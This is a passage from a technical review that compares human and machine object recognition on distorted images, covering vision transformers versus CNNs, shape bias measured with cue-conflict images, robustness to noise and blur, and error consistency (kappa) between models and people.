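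The benchmark's overall scores omit degradation levels at which people average less than 20% accuracy, so the list of omitted levels shows where human accuracy falls that low. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) later used the same human answers to test at which levels people still did reliably better than guessing.

| Distortion | Human accuracy passes 20% between | Not reliably above guessing at | People against CNNs, 2018 | People against the best models, 2021 |
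|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise (width) | 0.35 and 0.6 | 0.9 | far ahead | behind |
| Reduced contrast | 5% and 3% | 1% | slightly ahead | behind |
| High-pass filter (σ) | 0.7 and 0.55 | 0.45, 0.4 | far ahead | behind |
| Blur (σ) | 10 and 15 | 40 | far ahead | ahead |
| Phase noise | 120° and 150° | no level | slightly ahead | behind |
| Eidolon, coherence 1 (reach) | 32 and 64 | 128 | far ahead | behind |
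| Eidolon, coherence 0.3 (reach) | 16 and 32 | 32, 64, 128 | far ahead | behind |
| Eidolon, coherence 0 (reach) | 8 and 16 | 64, 128 | far ahead | behind |
| Rotation | no level | no level | far ahead | behind |

In 2018, uniform noise was one of the distortions on which people most clearly outperformed CNNs, but by 2021 it was among those on which the best models outperformed people. Geirhos and colleagues attribute the overall improvement on the benchmark to vision transformers, large training sets and combinations of the two, but do not report how each vision transformer did on noise. ViT-L (14M) may well have a higher noise threshold than people, but its overall average is not enough to establish that. ViT-S was so far behind overall that its size or training clearly mattered.

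The other sets in which models moved ahead vary widely, from faint images to scrambled ones. With eidolon distortions, people's tolerance depends strongly on coherence. Their accuracy stays above 20% up to a reach of 32 when coherence is 1, but only up to a reach of 8 when coherence is 0. With phase noise, people score slightly above chance even at 180 degrees. The remaining balance of coarse and fine structure may be enough for an occasional good guess.

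Blur is the only one of these nine sets on which people still outperformed models in 2021. People could still recognise some objects at σ = 10. The other four sets on which people did better were sketches, edge drawings, silhouettes and cue-conflict images, none of which has degradation levels. Models did better on stylised images, which also have no levels.

Rotation is the clearest example of a distortion that can be easy for people but hard for a model. In Xu and colleagues' analysis, turning an image by 90 or 270 degrees did not significantly change human accuracy, although turning it upside down did. The 2021 study included CNNs trained adversarially, on images with small changes calculated to cause errors. Rotating the image by 90 degrees reduced these networks' accuracy by 50%.

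### Distortions of equal difficulty for people

A noise width of 0.2 and a blur of σ = 5 are in different units, so nobody can say from the numbers alone which is the stronger distortion. Xu and colleagues put the levels on a common scale by measuring how far each one lowers human accuracy. They first convert an accuracy a, written as a fraction, to its logit, ln(a/(1 − a)). This stretches the scale near 0 and 1, where accuracies would otherwise bunch together. The score of a level is then

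Δ = (mean logit at that level − mean logit on undistorted images)/(standard deviation on undistorted images)

On undistorted images, the mean logit was 2.14 (about 89% accuracy) and the standard deviation was 0.28. An accuracy of 50% has a logit of 0, so its score is (0 − 2.14)/0.28, or −7.6. An accuracy of 75% gives −3.7, and 20% gives −12.6.

People's 50% threshold therefore falls at the same score for every distortion. If a model found the same distortions hard as people do, it would have roughly the same accuracy on all distortion levels with equal scores. For example, eidolon distortion with a reach of 8 and coherence 1, high-pass filtering with σ = 1 and blur with σ = 5 have equal scores. They look very different but lower human accuracy by similar amounts.

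Xu and colleagues ran 31 networks on 14 of the benchmark's sets and grouped the distortion levels into four ranges by how hard people found them. On undistorted and very mildly distorted images, most models were more accurate than people. As difficulty rose, model accuracy broadly followed the human trend, but the models departed from it at different points and in different ways. People's accuracy was more even across distortions of similar strength, while models did very well on some and very poorly on others.

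Blur was again the main exception to the models' good results. In the harder range, where people could still recognise some objects, people often outperformed the models on blurred images. With high-pass filtering and low contrast, people and models ranked in roughly the same order as at easier levels. The CNNs had particular trouble with blur. Two relatives of the plain vision transformer did well on high-pass filtering: Swin, which limits self-attention to small windows of the image, and MaxViT, which combines self-attention with convolution.

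This agrees with the 2021 results on the most important point, that models' difficulties are distributed differently from people's. It is weaker evidence about vision transformers specifically. The study groups EfficientNet, a CNN, with the vision transformers, and many of its networks date from 2022 or earlier. Its curves show only averages for model families, without printed accuracies, so they do not give a 50% threshold for an individual vision transformer either. The missing figures would not be hard to produce, because the images, human answers and testing software are public. Anyone with a newer model could run it at each noise width and interpolate as in the VGG-16 example.

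### When models do better than people

Researchers originally used distorted images because people were much better than models at recognising them. A model that came closer to human accuracy was then both more robust and more like people. Once models are more accurate than people, further gains in accuracy widen the difference from human performance.

*When Machines Outshine Humans in Object Recognition, Benchmarking Dilemma* (2024), a conference abstract by Darvishi Bayazi, Arefin and colleagues, compares people with recent models under frequency noise, which covers only a limited band of spatial frequencies. Experimenters can shift the band to find which frequencies an observer relies on, because accuracy falls most when the noise hides those. Earlier work had found that people use a band one octave wide (its highest frequency is twice its lowest), while networks use a wider and less stable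 band. The abstract reports that many recent models nevertheless recognise objects under this noise better than people do. It concludes that current benchmarks do not fully measure human vision and calls for tests based more closely on vision science. It gives no accuracy figures, so the size of the models' lead is unclear.

The objection is valid for any ranking based on accuracy alone. A(m) avoids part of the problem, since Noisy Student gains nothing from exceeding human accuracy. However, it scores a model that handles noise better than people no higher than one that handles it worse by the same amount. That is reasonable for a scientist looking for a model of human vision, but much less so for an engineer building a camera system. The 2021 paper presents its benchmark mainly as a source of insight into model behaviour and recommends looking at detailed plots, although it also publishes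 a ranking.

The comparison with people is also limited because the observers saw each image for only 200 milliseconds. The 2021 paper acknowledges that they might have scored higher with more time. The 2017 study gives another reason to think that the human curves are too low. It mixed all noise levels at random, and people tend to do better when images with the same noise level are shown together in a block. The 2021 experiments also presented their images in random order. A network that scores above the human curve has therefore outperformed people who saw each image briefly and could not prepare for its noise level. This does not show that the network would outperform people who had more time to look.

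## Stylised images and the use of shape or texture

One explanation for the robustness of vision transformers is that they recognise objects by shape, whereas CNNs rely more on texture. Noise and style changes alter an object's surface but largely preserve its outline, so a network that uses shape should lose less accuracy. This explanation holds only if vision transformers use shape more than CNNs do and if using shape makes a network more robust. Most of the evidence comes from stylised images and cue-conflict images, such as the cat with elephant skin.

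### Accuracy on stylised images

The best models in the 2021 benchmark outperformed people on stylised images. These models included both vision transformers and CNNs, so that result alone does not favour either architecture.

CNNs trained only on ImageNet do much worse. In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) tested 48 versions of ResNet-50, trained by different methods without outside data, on the benchmark's stylised images. The original version named 37.1% of the images correctly, and all but five versions scored below 50%. The two best scored about 91% and had been trained on stylised images. After one of them was trained further on ordinary photographs, its accuracy on stylised images fell to 45.0%.

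Better recognition of ordinary photographs brought almost no improvement on stylised images. The version most accurate on standard ImageNet images got 80.3% of them right, compared with 76.2% for the original, but it correctly identified only 38.4% of the stylised images.

Learning seems to carry over better from stylised images to photographs than the other way round. In 2018 Geirhos and colleagues tested this with all 1,000 ImageNet classes. A ResNet-50 trained on photographs had the correct class among its top five predictions for only 16.4% of stylised images, while one trained on stylised images did so for 82.6% of photographs. However, the second network started from weights pretrained on photographs, and that earlier training may explain some of its accuracy.

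A network can also get better at recognising stylised images without being trained on any. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, trained small CNNs on 20 ImageNet classes. A CNN trained only on photographs classified 42.0% of stylised images correctly, compared with 62.3% for one trained on both photographs and edge drawings. Edge drawings contain almost no texture, so this is fairly direct evidence that learning about outlines helps a network cope with a change of style.

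### How shape bias works as a measure

Shape bias is the share of shape answers among all answers to cue-conflict images that name either the shape or the texture category:

shape bias = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture)

N_shape is the number of answers that name the shape category, and N_texture is the number that name the texture category. A network that always names the shape category scores 100%, and one that always names the texture category scores 0%. The formula excludes answers that name neither. The invented results below, for 1,200 images, show how much information this can leave out.

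| | Shape | Texture | Neither | Shape bias | Shape answers among all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 540 | 180 | 480 | 75% | 45% |
| Network B | 90 | 30 | 1,080 | 75% | 7.5% |
| Network C before retraining | 300 | 700 | 200 | 30% | 25% |
| Network C after retraining | 300 | 100 | 800 | 75% | 25% |

Networks A and B have the same shape bias, although A's answers match the shape six times as often as B's. Network C's shape bias rises from 30% to 75% because its answers match the texture less often, while they match the shape no more often than before. Random guesses match the shape and the texture equally often, which gives a shape bias of about 50%, so poor recognition moves the score towards 50%.

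In the 2018 experiments of Geirhos and colleagues, ten people had an average shape bias of 95.9%. CNNs trained on ImageNet mostly classified images by texture, with a shape bias of 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. AlexNet was the worst of the four at recognising objects, so its higher score may partly reflect more guessing rather than greater use of shape. A larger CNN had a similar texture bias whether it was trained on ImageNet or on Open Images, a different photograph collection.

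These people had received neutral instructions. Another ten, told to answer by shape, gave almost the same results. A further ten were told to ignore shape and click on the texture category, but they still showed a substantial shape bias. People evidently find it hard to ignore an object's shape.

### Whether vision transformers use shape more than CNNs

*Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (Tuli, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2021) tested four vision transformers and a version of ResNet-50 on the cue-conflict images. The transformers were base and large models, each with 16- or 32-pixel patches. All five networks were trained on ImageNet-21K and ImageNet-1K. The transformers had a higher shape bias than the ResNet, though the paper gives the values only in a plot. Because the training images were the same, this is better evidence about architecture than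 the 2021 ranking, but the comparison includes only one CNN and the training procedures differed.

Tuli and colleagues then further trained the ResNet and the smallest transformer, ViT-B/32, on photographs altered by rotation, blanked-out rectangles, an edge filter, blur, colour distortion and noise. Shape bias rose in both networks, while accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images fell slightly, more so for the ResNet. Training can therefore change shape bias in both architectures, so the higher shape bias of vision transformers is not a fixed difference between them.

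Earlier work on CNNs had reached a similar conclusion. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) found that architecture and training objective had small effects on texture bias, while changes to the training images had a much larger one. Colour distortion, noise and blur reduced texture bias. Random cropping, a standard step in ImageNet training, increased it, plausibly because a close crop may show much of an animal's fur but little of its outline. CNNs trained on images with conflicting shape and texture learned to classify by shape at least as easily as by texture. CNNs can therefore use shape, but ordinary ImageNet training does little to encourage this.

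Networks without self-attention can also have a higher shape bias. *Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31* (2022) introduced RepLKNet, a CNN with unusually large filters of up to 31 × 31 positions, and reported that it had a much higher shape bias than Swin, a transformer that limits self-attention to small windows. A version of the same CNN with ordinary 3 × 3 filters scored about the same as ResNet-152. The paper attributes shape bias to how much of the image a layer can combine at once. This would explain why plain vision transformers score highly, since their self-attention covers the whole image, without assuming that self-attention itself increases shape bias.

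#### Larger and newer models

*Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) reports that ViT-22B matched human shape and texture preferences more closely than any other model at the time. But ViT-22B has far more weights and was trained on far more images than the earlier transformers, so its result cannot show which of the two mattered. More training images do not always increase shape bias. Gavrikov and Keuper also tested a ResNet-50 trained on 100 million additional images, which was generally more accurate than the original ResNet-50 but had the same shape bias, 21%.

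Vision-language models, which take in an image and answer in words, have not become steadily more human-like either. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) reports a shape bias of 68.2% for one version of InstructBLIP when it chose between categories. OpenAI's GPT-4V, from 2023, had one of the lowest shape biases in the study. The size of the language model had no clear relation to shape bias.

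*Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) uses probes, small classifiers that read a network's internal vectors rather than its answers, to predict which part of an image is an object and which is background. It then applies the probes, without further training, to artificial images that isolate one shape cue at a time. In several vision transformers, the probes tended to pick out enclosed regions and convex ones, whose outlines bulge outwards, but showed no clear tendency to pick out symmetrical regions. Since these images contained no helpful texture and no familiar objects, the vectors must carry some general information about shape.

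A network may contain shape information without using it to name objects. Hermann and colleagues recovered shape information from the internal layers of CNNs that classified images mostly by texture. The probe results therefore show that the information is available to vision transformers, but cue-conflict answers are better evidence of whether they use it.

### Objections to the cue-conflict test

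Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the standard reading of the 2018 results. They have three objections to the images and the procedure:

- The texture pictures contain more than texture. They also carry colour and pieces of shape, and a "bottle" texture made of many bottles is full of bottle outlines.
- Style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, so the image contains more evidence for the texture category than for the shape category.
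- People answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of the categories, which may have encouraged them to match shapes.

A 2018 experiment by Geirhos and colleagues gives some support to the objection about the background. They also filled an object's silhouette with another category's texture and left the background white. People again favoured shape, but the CNNs' texture bias was weaker. The researchers considered these images harder to interpret because the boundary between shape and texture was less clear.

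Burgert and colleagues also point out that ordinary photographs rarely contain the conflict between shape and texture found in cue-conflict images. A network might follow texture when the two conflict and still recognise objects well without it. The team therefore weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained.

They disrupted shape by cutting each image into a 3 × 3 or 6 × 6 grid and shuffling the pieces. They weakened texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the images to greyscale. Twenty people and a range of networks classified 800 images into the benchmark's 16 categories. People chose from written category names, which avoided the problem with the icons. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of each observer's accuracy on the original images.

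| | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Smoothed texture | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ViT-B | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| DeiT, a ViT with a different training method | 93.8% | 73.0% | 92.6% | 96.9% |
| CLIP, with a ViT-B | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

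The basic ResNet-50 kept about 80% of its accuracy when the filter weakened texture but only 28% after the finer shuffle. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs depend mainly on local shape, the form of an object's parts, and have no built-in texture bias. They also find that the plain ViT behaves much like the ResNet with modern training. With the finer shuffle, modern training raised the ResNet's score by 34 percentage points, and that ResNet and the ViT differed by only two. The ViT had a clearer advantage, about five points, when the filter weakened texture.

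The conclusion about CNNs is stronger than the experiment supports, because the manipulations were not equally strong. By the paper's measurements, the bilateral filter left about 52% of the texture information, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape information. Even a network that used both cues equally should therefore lose more accuracy after the shuffle. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their methods reduce a cue without eliminating it, and that shuffling adds artificial block edges. Comparisons between observers on the same manipulation are more reliable, and they show a large effect of training and a small effect of architecture.

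Mummadi and colleagues treat a large drop in accuracy on shuffled images as a sign that a network relies on shape. By that standard, people would rely on shape less than any network in the table, yet their shape bias on cue-conflict images is 96%. People can probably recognise a dog without its overall shape, from an intact piece such as its face, but still use overall shape when it is present, and so call a cat with elephant skin a cat.

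*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) also criticises the test and proposes separate scores for shape and texture. Shape bias is a share, so it can rise only if texture's share falls, whereas separate scores can show that a network is good at both. Swin-B was more sensitive to both cues than ViT-B, scoring 0.80 for shape and 0.75 for texture, compared with 0.72 and 0.64. The paper does not compare its transformers with its CNNs, because the transformers were trained on additional kinds of altered images. The same caution applies to many earlier claims that vision transformers use shape more than CNNs do.

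### Whether using shape makes a network more robust

The idea that relying on shape makes a model more robust comes in large part from a ResNet-50 that Geirhos and colleagues trained on stylised images in 2018. This training raised its shape bias from 22% to 81%. The model was also more accurate than the ordinary ResNet-50 on almost every distortion they tried, including uniform noise, phase noise, low contrast and eidolon distortions. It came close to human accuracy without having trained on any of these distortions. Geirhos and colleagues attributed this to the fact that noise easily corrupts local texture, while an object's shape stays relatively stable.

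Blur was the exception, as the network trained on stylised images did worse than the ordinary one. This result is hard to square with the explanation, because blur removes texture and a network that relies on shape should therefore do well. Geirhos and colleagues suggested, as one possible reason, that the network had come to depend on sharp edges. If so, it used a kind of shape information that blur destroys, unlike people, who have a strong shape bias and also recognise blurred objects well.

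Results on ImageNet-C, a collection of photographs with 15 kinds of simulated corruption, show the same split. The scores below are error rates relative to AlexNet's, so lower is better.

| Training images for ResNet-50 | Gaussian noise | Defocus blur | JPEG compression | Average of 15 corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 79.8 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 76.7 |
| Stylised images | 71.2 | 88.8 | 89.3 | 77.3 |
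| Both | 66.2 | 69.6 | 69.7 | 69.3 |

Training on stylised images alone reduced errors under noise but increased them under blur and compression, with no benefit on average. This network was also less accurate on clean photographs (60.2%, against 76.1% for the ordinary one), which would raise its error rate on every corruption. Training on both stylised images and ordinary photographs reduced errors under noise, blur and compression. The mixture makes the training images more varied and also makes shape more useful for classifying them, so either could explain the improvement.

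#### Separating shape from variety

Mummadi and colleagues tried to separate the effect of emphasising outlines from the effect of varying style. They trained several copies of ResNet-18, a smaller CNN, on different versions of the same 20 ImageNet classes. One copy trained only on ordinary photographs. The others trained on ordinary photographs together with altered images, which emphasised outlines in some versions and varied the style in others. All the copies reached about 87% accuracy on clean photographs, so differences in clean accuracy could not explain differences in accuracy on corrupted images.

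The researchers tested the networks on 100 cue-conflict images and on the ImageNet-C corruptions. The table gives the number of shape and texture answers and the shape bias calculated from them with the usual formula.

| Special training images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (photographs only) | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
| Edge drawings | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
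| Stylised edge drawings | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
| Edge drawings, then stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.6% |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
| Stylised edge drawings blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

Training on edge drawings quadrupled the number of shape answers but slightly reduced accuracy on corrupted images. Training on the blended images produced the most robust network, although it gave only 22 shape answers. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that the variety of styles makes networks robust and that the greater shape bias is mostly a by-product. They think the most useful training images vary widely in appearance but stay fairly close to natural photographs. Styles borrowed from other photographs worked nearly as well as styles from paintings.

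One step in their argument depends on how they measure shape bias. They describe the network trained on edge drawings as more shape-biased than the one trained on stylised photographs because it gave more shape answers. The usual formula reverses the order, because it excludes images for which a network named neither the shape nor the texture category. The second network named neither for most images and almost never named the texture. Their conclusion still holds, because the blended-image network scored lower than the edge-drawing network on both measures of shape use, yet was 17 points more accurate on corrupted images. With only 100 cue-conflict images, small differences in the counts mean little, but these differences are large.

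The evidence that using shape does not improve robustness is less clear for noise. The network trained on edge drawings classified 67.8% of images with speckle noise correctly, compared with 61.3% for the one trained on photographs. It did about equally well on blurred images and worse on frosted and pixelated ones. Learning about outlines may help somewhat with noise even though it does not improve robustness in general.

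Another experiment in the same paper suggests why varied training images work. Mummadi and colleagues kept the photograph-trained network's filters fixed and used corrupted images to adjust only its normalisation layers, which rescale the strength of its features. They did this separately for each corruption. Accuracy rose from 61.3% to 82.7% under speckle noise and from 43.0% to 77.3% under Gaussian blur. The network must already have had features that survived noise and blur, but with too little weight. Because the network was adjusted on the same corruption it was tested on, the result shows adaptation rather than robustness to new distortions.

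#### Shape bias across many networks

Gavrikov and Keuper examined the link between shape bias and accuracy across their 48 versions of ResNet-50. Using a single architecture rules out a misleading correlation caused by architectural differences that affect both shape bias and robustness. Accuracy on corrupted images is averaged over 19 kinds of corruption at five strengths.

| Version of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on corrupted images |
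|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21% | 76.2% | 41.1% |
| Stylised images only | 81% | 60.2% | 39.8% |
| Strong adversarial training | 72% | 54.5% | 28.8% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix, which vary the training images | 52% | 75.8% | 59.5% |
| Noisy images | 51% | 67.2% | 44.4% |
| Modern training recipe | 17% | 80.3% | 50.0% |

The version with the modern recipe had a lower shape bias than the original but was nine points more accurate on corrupted images. Strong adversarial training raised shape bias to 72% and lowered accuracy by 12 points. The most robust version, which combined two methods of varying the training images, had an intermediate shape bias of 52%. Across the group, a higher shape bias went with lower accuracy on ordinary photographs and did not reliably predict accuracy on corrupted ones.

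Shape bias was more closely related to accuracy on sketches, artistic renditions and stylised images than to accuracy on corrupted images. Among the networks without adversarial training, those with a higher shape bias tended to be moderately more accurate on such pictures. This makes sense because the pictures lack the textures of ImageNet photographs. A preference for shape may therefore help with a change of style but not much with corruption.

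These are correlations, so shape might still help if everything else stayed the same. The average also combines noise with blur, weather effects and compression, so it could hide a benefit specific to noise. Gavrikov and Keuper found similar patterns in a smaller group of ViT-B/16 models trained only on ImageNet-1K with five different methods. Their study provides little evidence about web-scale models, whose training data might change both shape bias and robustness.

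The evidence that shape bias makes vision transformers more robust is therefore also weak. Tuli and colleagues found that their transformers had a higher shape bias than a ResNet trained on the same images. But adding noise and blur to training images can raise shape bias in either architecture, and would also be expected to improve robustness directly. A vision transformer that relies on shape and tolerates noise may have developed both traits through its training images, without one causing the other.

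## Whether models and people fail on the same images

ViT-L (14M), the large vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, was slightly more accurate than the average person on the 2021 benchmark, but its accuracy does not show which images it got wrong. A person and a network with equal accuracy probably depend on similar information if they miss the same noisy photographs, because the noise has destroyed what both needed. If they miss different ones, each can use something in the image that the other cannot.

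Shared errors are a good sign for a scientist who wants a model of human vision. Engineers have reasons to want either shared or different errors. Xu and colleagues argue that a system with human-like errors is easier to predict, but a person can correct a network's mistakes only on images that the person recognises.

### Measuring agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure is the share of images on which two observers are both right or both wrong. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* calls this observed consistency and explains that high accuracy alone can make it high. Two observers with 95% accuracy each must agree on at least 90% of the images, even if they never miss the same one.

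Error consistency corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement that unrelated errors would produce. If the observers' accuracies are p₁ and p₂, then

expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

The first term is the share of images that both get right by chance, and the second is the share that both get wrong. For two observers at 80%, the total is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. Error consistency, written κ (kappa), is then

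κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement)

If the two observers actually agree on 76% of the images, κ is (0.76 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.25. For 100 images, the counts could be as follows.

| | Expected from unrelated errors | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 68 |
| Only one right | 32 | 24 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 8 |

The observers share twice as many errors as expected by chance, but each misses 12 images that the other gets right. A κ of 1 means they are right and wrong on exactly the same images, 0 means they agree as often as expected by chance, and a negative value means they agree less often than that.

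Mixing easy and hard images can make κ misleadingly high. For example, two observers whose errors are unrelated might both score 95% at a mild noise level and 15% at a strong one. At each level κ is 0. Pooling the two levels gives both observers an accuracy of 55%, with an expected agreement of 50.5% and an observed agreement of 82.5%, so κ is about 0.65. This value reflects only that both observers find strong noise harder than mild noise. The benchmark avoids the problem by calculating κ separately for each person at each level, then averaging over levels, people and image sets.

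A difference in accuracy also limits κ. Two observers with accuracies of 95% and 75% must disagree on at least 20% of the images, so their κ cannot exceed 0.27. A network that is much better or much worse than people at a given distortion level will therefore have a low κ at that level, even if its errors are as similar to theirs as possible.

With few images, κ is imprecise. A common approximation for its standard error is

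√(observed × (1 − observed)/N)/(1 − expected)

where N is the number of images. Most graded sets have 160 images per level. In the example with 76% agreement, that gives a standard error of 0.11 and a 95% range from about 0.04 to 0.46. The problem is worse for very mild distortions. At 95% accuracy each observer misses only eight of the 160 images, and the standard error can be twice as large.

Averaging over many levels and people greatly reduces the error. The same approximation suggests a standard error of roughly 0.01 for a model's average over all 17 sets. Small differences between the published averages, which are given to three decimal places, are therefore unreliable.

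### Accuracy and error consistency on the benchmark

In 2021, ViT-L (14M) ranked second among the 52 networks for accuracy but 20th for error consistency (κ) with people. Its κ of 0.206 was almost the same as that of a plain ResNet-50, which was 17 percentage points less accurate. The table uses the benchmark's labels for the amount of training data.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy rank | κ with people | κ rank |
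|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy Student, a CNN (300M) | 82.9% | 1 | 0.169 | 45 |
| ViT-L (14M) | 73.3% | 2 | 0.206 | 20 |
| CLIP, with a ViT-B (400M) | 70.8% | 3 | 0.281 | 1 |
| ViT-L (1M) | 70.6% | 4 | 0.222 | 12 |
| ViT-B (14M) | 66.9% | 13 | 0.209 | 17 |
| ViT-B (1M) | 65.8% | 14 | 0.223 | 11 |
| BiT-M ResNet-50x1, a CNN (14M) | 65.4% | 15 | 0.240 | 4 |
| ViT-S (1M) | 57.9% | 24 | 0.216 | 13 |
| ResNet-50, a CNN (1M) | 55.9% | 31 | 0.208 | 18 |
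| ResNet-50 with the strongest adversarial training (1M) | 50.1% | 43 | 0.240 | 5 |

Every model agreed with people far less than people agreed with each other. Even CLIP's score is not far above the κ of 0.25 in the worked example. ViT-L (14M) would have come fourth if the models were ranked by observed consistency, because raw agreement rises with accuracy.

Unequal accuracy limits how high κ can be, but this explains only part of the gap. The accuracy of ViT-L (14M) typically differed from an observer's by 19 percentage points in a single condition. If the observer scored 80% and the model 61%, κ could still reach 0.56. The model's average κ is well below that, so it must often have failed on images that people recognised and succeeded on images that they missed.

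The five plain vision transformers scored between 0.206 and 0.223 on error consistency with humans, and the differences between them are small enough to be mostly sampling error. They scored near or above the best of the 24 standard CNNs trained on ImageNet-1K (0.212), but below most of the CNNs with larger training sets. A regression by Geirhos and colleagues across all 52 models associated transformers with higher error consistency than CNNs (p = 0.02), but CLIP's unusually high score may account for much of that effect because the data include so few transformers. Error consistency was much more strongly associated with training set size in the same regression.

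#### Noise, blur and stylisation

The overall average combines 12 image sets on which the best models outperformed people with five on which people were still ahead. On the 12, which include uniform noise and stylised images, more accurate models did not make more human-like errors. On the other five (blur, sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings and cue-conflict images), accuracy predicted error consistency almost perfectly, so a model that recognised more blurred images also tended to fail on the same ones as people.

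Part of this split probably follows from how κ works. While a model is less accurate than people, each improvement brings its accuracy closer to theirs and raises the highest κ it can reach. Once the model is more accurate than people, further improvement comes from images that people miss, which lowers that maximum. This cannot be the whole explanation, because if it were, models near human accuracy should have agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another.

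On sketches, some models trained on large datasets, especially CLIP, agreed with people almost as much as people agreed with each other. Geirhos and colleagues also identified the first models whose errors were more consistent with people's than with those of standard networks.

#### Agreement between networks

Most networks agreed with one another far more than with people. On sketches, standard CNNs, vision transformers and adversarially trained networks all tended to miss the same images. The next table gives κ between an ordinary ResNet-50 and four other networks, including BagNet-9, a CNN that can use only patches of 9 × 9 pixels.

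| ResNet-50 compared with | Sketches | Stylised | Edge drawings | Silhouettes | Cue-conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, another CNN | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| ViT-S | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| ResNet-50 trained on stylised images | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| BagNet-9 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.44 |

On all five sets, the ResNet-50 agreed more with ViT-S than with a second ResNet-50, which was trained on stylised images, although the difference on silhouettes was negligible. Self-attention therefore did not make ViT-S's errors very different from the ResNet-50's. The two ResNets barely agreed beyond chance on stylised images, but their accuracy there also differed greatly, which limits κ. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that flexible networks trained on the same photographs learn the same shortcuts, whatever their architecture. BagNet-9 cannot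 use many of those shortcuts because it processes only a small patch at a time.

### Why a test on cue-conflict images favoured vision transformers

Tuli and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about vision transformers in the same year. All four of their transformers were more consistent with people, as measured by κ, than their one ResNet, a BiT-M ResNet-50x1. The order was reversed on the benchmark, where the same type of ResNet scored 0.240, above both transformers with the 14M label.

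The main reason is probably the choice of images. Tuli and colleagues used only cue-conflict images, such as the cat with elephant skin, and counted the shape category as correct. People nearly always answer by shape, so a network with a higher shape bias will usually correctly classify more of the images that people get right. Cue-conflict images are also one of the five benchmark sets on which accuracy and error consistency rise together. This set counts for only one seventeenth of the overall benchmark score, and most of the other sets test tolerance of noise, scrambling or other distortions.

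The studies also differ in how they convert ImageNet classes into the 16 categories. Tuli and colleagues summed the probabilities within each category instead of averaging them, which could change a network's wrong answers and perhaps some of its right ones.

#### Which categories observers confuse

κ treats all wrong answers alike. Calling a car a truck counts the same as calling it a dog, although the first mistake seems more human. Tuli and colleagues therefore also compared how errors are distributed. For each observer they calculated what share of all errors fell in each group, then measured the distance between two such distributions, p and q:

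JS(p, q) = √((D(p‖m) + D(q‖m))/2), where m = (p + q)/2 and D(p‖m) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/mᵢ)

This is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when the two distributions are identical. It uses shares of errors, so an observer's total number of errors does not directly affect it. It compares distributions rather than individual images, so two observers can have a distance of zero without misclassifying any of the same images.

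The simpler version groups errors by the true category and compares how often observers miss cars, dogs and so on. By this measure the transformers were again closer to people. The detailed version uses all 240 combinations of a true category and a wrong answer (16 × 15), and here the ResNet was closer. Tuli and colleagues point out that shape bias excludes answers that match neither shape nor texture, while the detailed version includes them. The transformers may therefore have used shape more often but made mistakes that were less like people's when their answers matched neither cue. But with only 1,280 images for 240 kinds of error, many of the estimated shares for each kind must be very uncertain.

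Further training on altered photographs raised the shape bias of both architectures, meaning that they chose shape over texture more often. But the ResNet's errors became less like people's, as its error consistency with them (κ) fell significantly and its detailed distance rose. The transformer's error consistency did not change significantly.

### Mild and severe distortion

Averaging over distortion levels can hide changes in the pattern of errors as images get harder. Xu and colleagues looked for such changes by dividing their scale of human difficulty into ranges. They call a level more out-of-distribution (OOD) if people find it harder, because nobody can list all the images a person has learned from.

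They fitted a Gaussian mixture to the difficulty scores, which treats the scores as coming from several overlapping bell curves. Two standard criteria that penalise unnecessary complexity both favoured four curves, and these define four ranges:

| Range | Xu and colleagues' name | Human recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Undistorted or very mild | Reference | Close to normal |
| Mild | Near-OOD | Moderately lower accuracy |
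| Severe | Far-OOD | Much lower accuracy, but still above guessing |
| Unrecognisable | Extreme-OOD | No better than guessing |

The last range contains 11 of the 65 distorted conditions. Xu and colleagues exclude it from their comparison of models.

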